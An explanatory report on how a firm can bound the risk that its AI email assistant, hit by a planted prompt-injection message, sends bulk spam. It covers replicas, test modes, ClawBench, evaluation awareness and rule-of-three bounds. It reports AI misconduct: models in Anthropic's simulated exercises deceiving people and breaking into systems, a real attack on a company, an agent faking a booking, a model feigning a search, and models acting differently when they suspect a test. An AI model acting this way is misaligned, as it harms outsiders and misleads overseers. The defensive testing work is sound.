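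Baek and colleagues also recorded how often an agent failed to reach the step where it could have leaked anything. For one model on Korea's system, this happened in 19.1% of the safety checks in one set of scenarios. Counting those checks as passes would have given the agent credit for safety when it had only got stuck. The firm needs the same count, because a test doesn't show whether an assistant can resist the planted message if the assistant never opens it.

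The firm can't install Gmail, but it can run an ordinary mail server with no connection to the outside. The assistant's messages would arrive there, and employees could answer them. This would show whether the assistant carries on after people reply, which the gateway alone can't show, so there would be even less left to learn from a live test.

### A provider's test mode

Some providers run a safe target for testing. Amazon SES, a service that lets programs send email, has a mailbox simulator, which AWS describes as a mail server that imitates different events depending on the address the sender writes to. One address produces a bounce, the notice that a message couldn't be delivered, and another produces a spam complaint.

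Before the simulator existed, developers often had to set up outside addresses and create bounces by hand. According to AWS, this counted towards their sending quota and could damage their reputation. Mail to the simulator does neither. AWS also says that a simulated bounce doesn't put a valid address on its blacklist, and its *Reputation metrics messages* confirms that complaints from the simulator don't count towards a sender's complaint rate.

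An agent tester could use the Amazon SES mailbox simulator to check whether an assistant stops sending when bounces and complaints come back. But the exemptions that make the simulator harmless also prevent it from showing how AWS would react to the same mail sent to real people. It covers only SES, so the tester would learn nothing from it about Gmail's limits.

Payment test modes have much the same limitation. They typically accept special card numbers and return realistic approvals and refusals without moving any money, so testers can check whether an agent handles a declined card, but not whether a bank's fraud team would notice its purchases. Some CAPTCHA services also give website owners test keys that make every check pass. These keys are useful on the owner's test site, but because they turn the protection off, they can't be used to measure how well it works.

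### A real session without the last step

*ClawBench* comes closest to live use because its software blocks only the final request. A person first completed each task to identify that request, and the software blocks any matching request from the agent.

When Zhang and colleagues checked this on all 153 tasks, the software blocked the right request every time and never interfered with ordinary browsing. But they used human sessions, and an agent might find another way to submit the same form. They acknowledge that the protection covers only the listed requests. They also left out tasks that involved several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or payments they couldn't safely intercept.

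Each message in a bulk mailing is irreversible once sent, so blocking only the last one wouldn't be enough. When the firm's gateway blocks a message, it also has to return a response to the assistant. If it returns an error, the assistant may retry, and the firm will be measuring how it handles errors. If it falsely reports success, the assistant carries on as it might in real use, but nobody receives the messages, so nobody complains. The firm should probably use the false report and stop each run at its cap.

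### What live websites do to the results

*PersonaCUABench* also dropped 12 tasks on live websites because the sites blocked automated visitors or didn't load. This keeps a block from counting as the agent's failure, but the remaining sites are unusually tolerant of automation. *ClawBench* generally counts a run as a failure if a block prevents the agent from finishing, so its scores partly measure how much automation the sites allow, not just how well the agent performs.

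Zhang and colleagues note that sites change over time, show different versions to different visitors, and vary by region and account, so another team can't count on repeating a run exactly. They also say that costs limited how many repeat trials they could report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for one pass through all 153 tasks.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) says that general navigation needs live sites, but it uses replicas for tasks such as collecting large amounts of information from product pages, because live listings and review counts change too often to mark the answers reliably. This division is sensible, and the firm's question also belongs on a replica or the firm's own server, since it needs many runs with the same planted message and doesn't depend much on how Gmail's pages look.

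### Anthropic's simulated replication

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises provide the most direct evidence on whether a simulation can reproduce real misbehaviour. Severe harm in these exercises included faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Opus 5 did severe harm in 31% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Mythos 5 in 82%.

The simulation brought out the kind of behaviour that had occurred on the real internet, but it is less convincing as a ranking of risk. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, did severe harm in 22% of simulated runs, a lower rate than either of the two newer models that Anthropic considers improvements. However, when Anthropic restarted models from the moment Opus 4.7 had found that company, the newer models held back more often than Opus 4.7 did.

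Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in tasks did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI's agents carried out the real attack, so the production models' results don't show whether the simulation would have revealed that risk beforehand.

The rates are harder to interpret because the models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm only after calling the situation fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the machines as real but the people as bots or actors.

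One reassuring possibility is that the newer models recognised the scenario as fake, correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, and played along. If so, the 31% and 33% overstate how often these models would act this way towards real people. Anthropic admits that its automated auditor sometimes reveals that a scenario is fake, for example by writing messages from supposed humans that read like a language model's.

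On the other interpretation, a model concludes "this is simulated" because that allows it to finish the task. Mythos 5 produced the same claim on the real internet, where it was false. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute, because many of its training environments are simulations and its models may treat an unclear environment as another one. If this interpretation is right, the harmful behaviour could well carry over to real systems.

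The replication can't show which of these interpretations is right, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated is always correct inside a simulation. Telling the interpretations apart would require runs in which the model says this and is wrong. The real incidents are runs of this kind, but there are only a few, and no responsible tester would set up more.

### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

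Models often behave differently when they suspect a test, but not always in the same direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted how strongly models represented being in a test, and safety-related behaviour became better or worse depending on the model. A later study by Aranguri and Bloom found that models that say they suspect a test often behave more safely.

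*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and found a similar pattern. The three open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when it mentioned one and 39% of the time when it didn't. If this holds elsewhere, simulated tests make agents look safer than they are, whereas Anthropic's exercises may have made them look more dangerous.

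The difference may come from what the model thinks the test is for. A robot told to do something hazardous might guess that the examiners want a refusal, while an agent in a hacking exercise might guess that they want a successful attack. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated evaluation, then that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. This explanation is only a guess, and the robot figures don't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because an obvious hazard may be both easier to refuse and more likely to look like a test.

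An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also spoil a test without making the agent more or less safe. Baek and colleagues found that agents rarely showed this awareness openly, and only in the flight-booking scenario. One agent looked for a test payment button after a card error. Another couldn't open the booking site, decided that it was in a demo, and made up the reservation.

The firm can reduce the obvious clues, as the two institutes did when they masked local domain names and file paths. It can also count the runs in which the assistant mentions a test and report their results separately. In the remaining runs, the assistant may still suspect a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

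### Questions only the provider can answer

| What the firm wants to know | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the assistant be tricked into sending bulk mail at all? | Imitated tools |
| How often does this happen with a given planted message? | The firm's own mail server |
| Does it stop when someone complains? | The firm's own mail server, with employees replying |
| Does it work with Gmail's real interface? | A real session with every outgoing message held back |
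| Would Gmail remove the planted message before the assistant read it? | Google |
| When would Google slow, block or suspend the account? | Google, beyond the limits it publishes |
| Would a person at Google investigate, and for how long? | Google |

Even a live test would answer the last three questions poorly. It would show only what happened to one account on one day. Google may treat a customer's ten-year-old mailbox quite differently from a new test account, and it can change its thresholds a week later. Repeating the test on many accounts to find the pattern would amount to probing Google's defences, which its rules forbid without express permission.

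Google could answer much more safely, for instance by running the firm's planted message and a burst of sample mail through a copy of its filters without delivering anything. It probably wouldn't share the exact result, but it might say whether its filters would normally stop the burst.

According to AWS's *Using reputation metrics to track bounce and complaint rates* (2026), SES customers can see the same information that the SES team uses to judge the health of their accounts. This shows a sender her account's current standing, but not how AWS would respond if she sent 300 messages in ten minutes.

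Without an answer from Google, the firm can still decide whether to release the feature. It can assume that Google would stop nothing and require the assistant and the firm's gateway to be safe enough without Google's help.

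## How can a test that cannot be run safely still yield a bound?

If the firm assumes that Google would stop nothing, it can put an upper bound on the harm without sending any mail through Gmail. An upper bound is a value that the true rate should not exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

### Splitting the risk

Spam reaches people only if the assistant tries to send it and Google lets it through. For any one task,

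P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(Google does not stop it, given an attempt)

The firm can measure the first factor on its own mail server. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar separation, with one sandbox to measure whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass the software that enforces the rules.

The second factor depends on Google's defences, which the firm shouldn't probe. But no probability is greater than 1, so the firm can put 1 in its place:

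P(harm) ≤ P(attempt)

If Google in fact stops nine bursts in ten, the true harm is a tenth of the bound, and the bound still holds.

The attempt rate is a ceiling on the harm that Google's defences prevent. The defences can also cause harm, such as locking a customer out of her mailbox. In the worst case Google reacts to every attempt, so the attempt rate is also a ceiling on this harm, as long as each attempt leads to at most one lock-out. It doesn't cover false alarms set off by the assistant's ordinary mail.

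### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant has the same unknown chance p of attempting bulk mail in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no attempt in one run is 1 − p, and the chance of no attempt in n runs is (1 − p)^n. If the firm sees no attempts, it can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would become surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a 5% chance,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

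n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact answer is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 runs, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the rule gives 1%.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients and told surgeons to remember it when they had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

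The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at most about 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. That chance would depend on what the firm believed before the test. A firm that wants 99% confidence can replace 3 with 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the choice of confidence level can matter when the data are preliminary.

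An upper bound is also a poor estimate. If the assistant's true rate were 0.1%, 300 runs would still show no attempts about 74% of the time, so the firm can't tell that rate from zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects of a drug look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that conservative bounds can backfire when used in a later decision. Suppose one assistant made no attempts in 300 runs and another made five in 3,000. Their bounds are about 1% and 0.35%, so a firm that picked the lower bound would choose the assistant that made five attempts, largely because it had tested that one more. It should test the first assistant further before choosing.

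### The email assistant

Suppose the firm runs 300 tasks on its own mail server, each with a different planted message. The assistant opens every message but never tries to send the requested mail. The upper bound on the chance that it would try is then about 1% per task.

The firm expects the assistant to handle 200 tasks a day for its customers. At 1%, that is up to 2 attempts a day. The firm's gateway caps each task at 20 messages, so the bound is 40 unwanted messages a day.

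These figures are averages. With 200 independent tasks and a 1% rate, about one day in 20 would bring five or more attempts, or up to 100 messages. The calculation treats every customer's task as if it contained a planted message, which is a large exaggeration. If only 1 task in 100 did, the bound would fall to 2 attempts every 100 days. But attackers decide how many messages they plant, so the firm shouldn't rely on today's share. The calculation also assumes that the assistant is no more likely to send bulk mail when nobody has planted anything.

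The weakest assumption is that the assistant behaves towards real mail as it did towards the firm's invented mail. The firm can show how much depends on this by repeating the calculation with higher real rates:

| Real rate compared with the replica's | Attempts a day | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 40 |
| 3 times | 6 | 120 |
| 10 times | 20 | 400 |
| An attempt in every task | 200 | 4,000 |

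A factor of 10 is plausible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then compared how often it misbehaved with how often it did so after release. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. It covered cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers attribute the error mostly to differences between their test software and the live product. The firm doesn't have real users' conversations to start from, as they did, so it has little reason to expect better forecasts.

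If the firm suspects that the real rate is higher than the replica's, it can compensate with more runs. Keeping the bound at 40 messages takes about 900 clean runs if the real rate is three times the replica's, and about 3,000 if it is ten times. But the firm can't learn from those runs whether the right factor is 3 or 10.

### When the assistant makes an attempt

If the firm sees some attempts, it can no longer use the rule of three, but the reasoning is the same. It looks for the rate at which seeing k attempts *or fewer* in n runs would have a 5% chance:

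Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The result is a Clopper–Pearson bound, which most statistics software can calculate.

| Attempts seen | Bound after 300 runs | Messages a day at that bound | Runs needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40 | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 63 | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 83 | 628 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software trained by trial and error, follows the same pattern with a looser limit. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, a tester needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

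The firm has to choose the number of runs before it starts. If it planned 300, saw one attempt, and then kept going to 473 to try to get back under 1%, it would have given itself a second chance to pass, and its real confidence would be below 95%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever she stops. It limits the chance that the next run contains a *kind* of failure she has not seen before. This would also be useful to the firm, because counting only bulk mail would miss an assistant that forwarded someone's tax records.

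Most firms that saw an attempt would change the assistant. They would then have to restart the count from zero, not just drop the one bad run and keep the other 299, because the tests behind a reliability claim must all use the same version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a requirement for self-driving cars.

### Where the bound fails

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the firm had written only 30 planted messages and run each one ten times. Runs with the same message tend to end the same way, so these 300 runs provide less information than 300 independent runs would. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs per message, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.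 With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158, and the bound rises to about 1.9%. If ρ were 1, they would count as 30, and the bound would be about 10%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends calculating the published figure with a statistical model of the dependence between runs.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results depend on one another, a system that never failed can deserve less confidence than one that sometimes did. One possible explanation is that 300 identical results may mean the tester has in effect run one test 300 times.

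Multiplying average probabilities is also dangerous when events share a cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden condition decides whether every step of a task succeeds. If the condition holds 1% of the time, each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 1 in 100 because both succeed whenever the condition holds. The firm would make the same mistake if it multiplied the chance of an attempt by the chance that its gateway fails, when a single software fault might cause both.

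The 1% is an average over the planted messages the firm wrote, but an attacker can search for one that works and send it to everybody. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the most dangerous ones. When it used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The firm could similarly run each planted message many times and report the worst ones separately. However, unlike real attackers, the simulated ones in that study didn't learn from their failures.

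An attacker can also keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Repeated attempts are more dangerous if progress from failed attempts carries over. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task in which an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. At 97.5% confidence, these results limit the chance of completing the task to 1% over as many as 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Planted messages that stay in a mailbox and build on each other would be closer to the second case. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a clean test record does not limit the risk from an attacker who holds back until the test is over.

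A replica may also change the assistant's behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations. If the firm's assistant is more careful when it suspects a test, all 300 runs have the same bias, and increasing the number to 3,000 would not remove it. Kaur points out more generally that a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on another kind unless something links the two. For instance, if all the planted messages were in English, the bound would apply to Korean ones only if the firm had reason to think that language makes no difference.

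The bound no longer holds once the assistant changes, which can happen without the firm's involvement if the developer updates the model the firm rents. A new Gmail feature that puts more text in front of the assistant would also require new runs. A change in Google's spam defences wouldn't, because the firm never relied on them.

### A bound or a cap?

The figure of 40 messages combines a statistical limit of 1%, which depends on the assumptions above, with a cap of 20 messages per task, which the gateway enforces however the assistant behaves. Without the cap, the firm could say how often attempts might happen but not how many messages each might send.

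With the cap alone, the firm could still say that 200 tasks can't produce more than 4,000 messages a day. A second cap would limit messages that no customer has approved to 50 a day in total, even if the replica's results turned out to be worthless. It would depend only on the gateway working, which the firm can test directly. But a customer who asks the assistant to invite 30 people to a party would have to approve the messages herself.

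A firm can decide to deploy based on a cap alone if everyone who would bear the worst case the cap allows can tolerate that outcome. The firm would still like to know the failure rate, but doesn't need it. A statistical bound is enough if any single failure is minor and easy to fix, so only the frequency of failures matters, and if the firm would make the same decision at several times the measured rate.

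For some harms, neither a cap nor a bound is enough. One message can leak a customer's medical history, so a cap of 20 would not prevent it, and a 1% bound would allow two leaks a day. For actions like this, the firm should require approval from a person or remove the assistant's access to the data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, similarly allows irreversible actions on live systems only with limits on scope and rate, and with human confirmation for the risky ones.

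For the bulk-mail feature, the firm could also lower the cap from 20 messages per task to 2. The bound would then be 40 messages a day again at ten times the replica's rate. This takes much less work than 3,000 more runs, and the cap limits the number of messages in each attempt even if the factor of 10 is wrong.

### What to write in the report

A statement such as "we observed no harmful behaviour" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. AI developers often don't provide such details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count and an exact total, and no information on how far the runs depended on each other.

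The firm could write something like this:

> From 4 to 8 January 2027, we ran version 4.2 of our assistant on 300 tasks on our own mail server, a number we fixed in advance. Each task contained a different planted message asking for bulk mail. The assistant opened all 300 messages and never tried to send the mail, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0% per task. In a separate test, our gateway refused every message above its cap of 20 per task. We assumed that the tasks are independent, that the assistant responds to real mail as it did to ours, and that Google stops nothing. Under these assumptions, 200 tasks a day would produce at most 40 unwanted messages a day on average. If the real rate is 3 or 10 times that bound, the figure is 120 or 400, and if every task fails, it is 4,000. We did not test Google's rate limits, spam filters or account locks, and we do not know how many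 customers they might lock out. We also did not test attackers who adapt to the assistant's replies, messages in languages other than English, or any other version of the assistant.

If the assistant had failed to open 60 of the planted messages, the firm would have to leave those runs out, and the bound would rise to 3/240, or 1.25%.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Here the weakest piece is the assumption about real mail, for which the firm has no evidence of its own. The firm can fairly claim the 1% for its mail server, but it should present the 40 messages a day as a calculation that depends on that assumption.

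### Is the result useless without testing Google's defences?

A critic might object that the firm's bound ignores the large amount of spam that providers stop. The bound could therefore be far too high, perhaps high enough to keep a harmless feature off the market.

The bound may well be too high, but a live test would hardly lower it. Suppose the firm sent one burst through Gmail and Google stopped it. By the same reasoning as before, the 95% upper bound on the chance that Google lets a burst through would be 0.95, which reduces the 40 messages to 38. To bring that chance down to 10%, Google would have to stop 29 independent bursts out of 29, and sending that many would amount to a spam campaign. Multiplying two 95% bounds also lowers the firm's confidence in the result to about 90%.

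The assumption that Google stops nothing may also be fairly realistic here, because the gateway cuts off each attempt after 20 messages, and a burst that small might never attract Google's attention.

If 40 messages a day is acceptable, the firm can release the feature without knowing anything about Google's defences. It needs Google's help if the bound is still too high at the lowest cap customers will accept, or if it wants to know how many customers Google would lock out and for how long. Google could help without revealing its thresholds. If it said that it stops at least nine in ten bursts of this kind, the bound on delivered mail would fall from 40 messages to 4, though the firm would have to trust that figure. If Google declines to answer, the firm has to keep the factor at 1, and if the bound is still too high, it should continue asking customers to approve each message.
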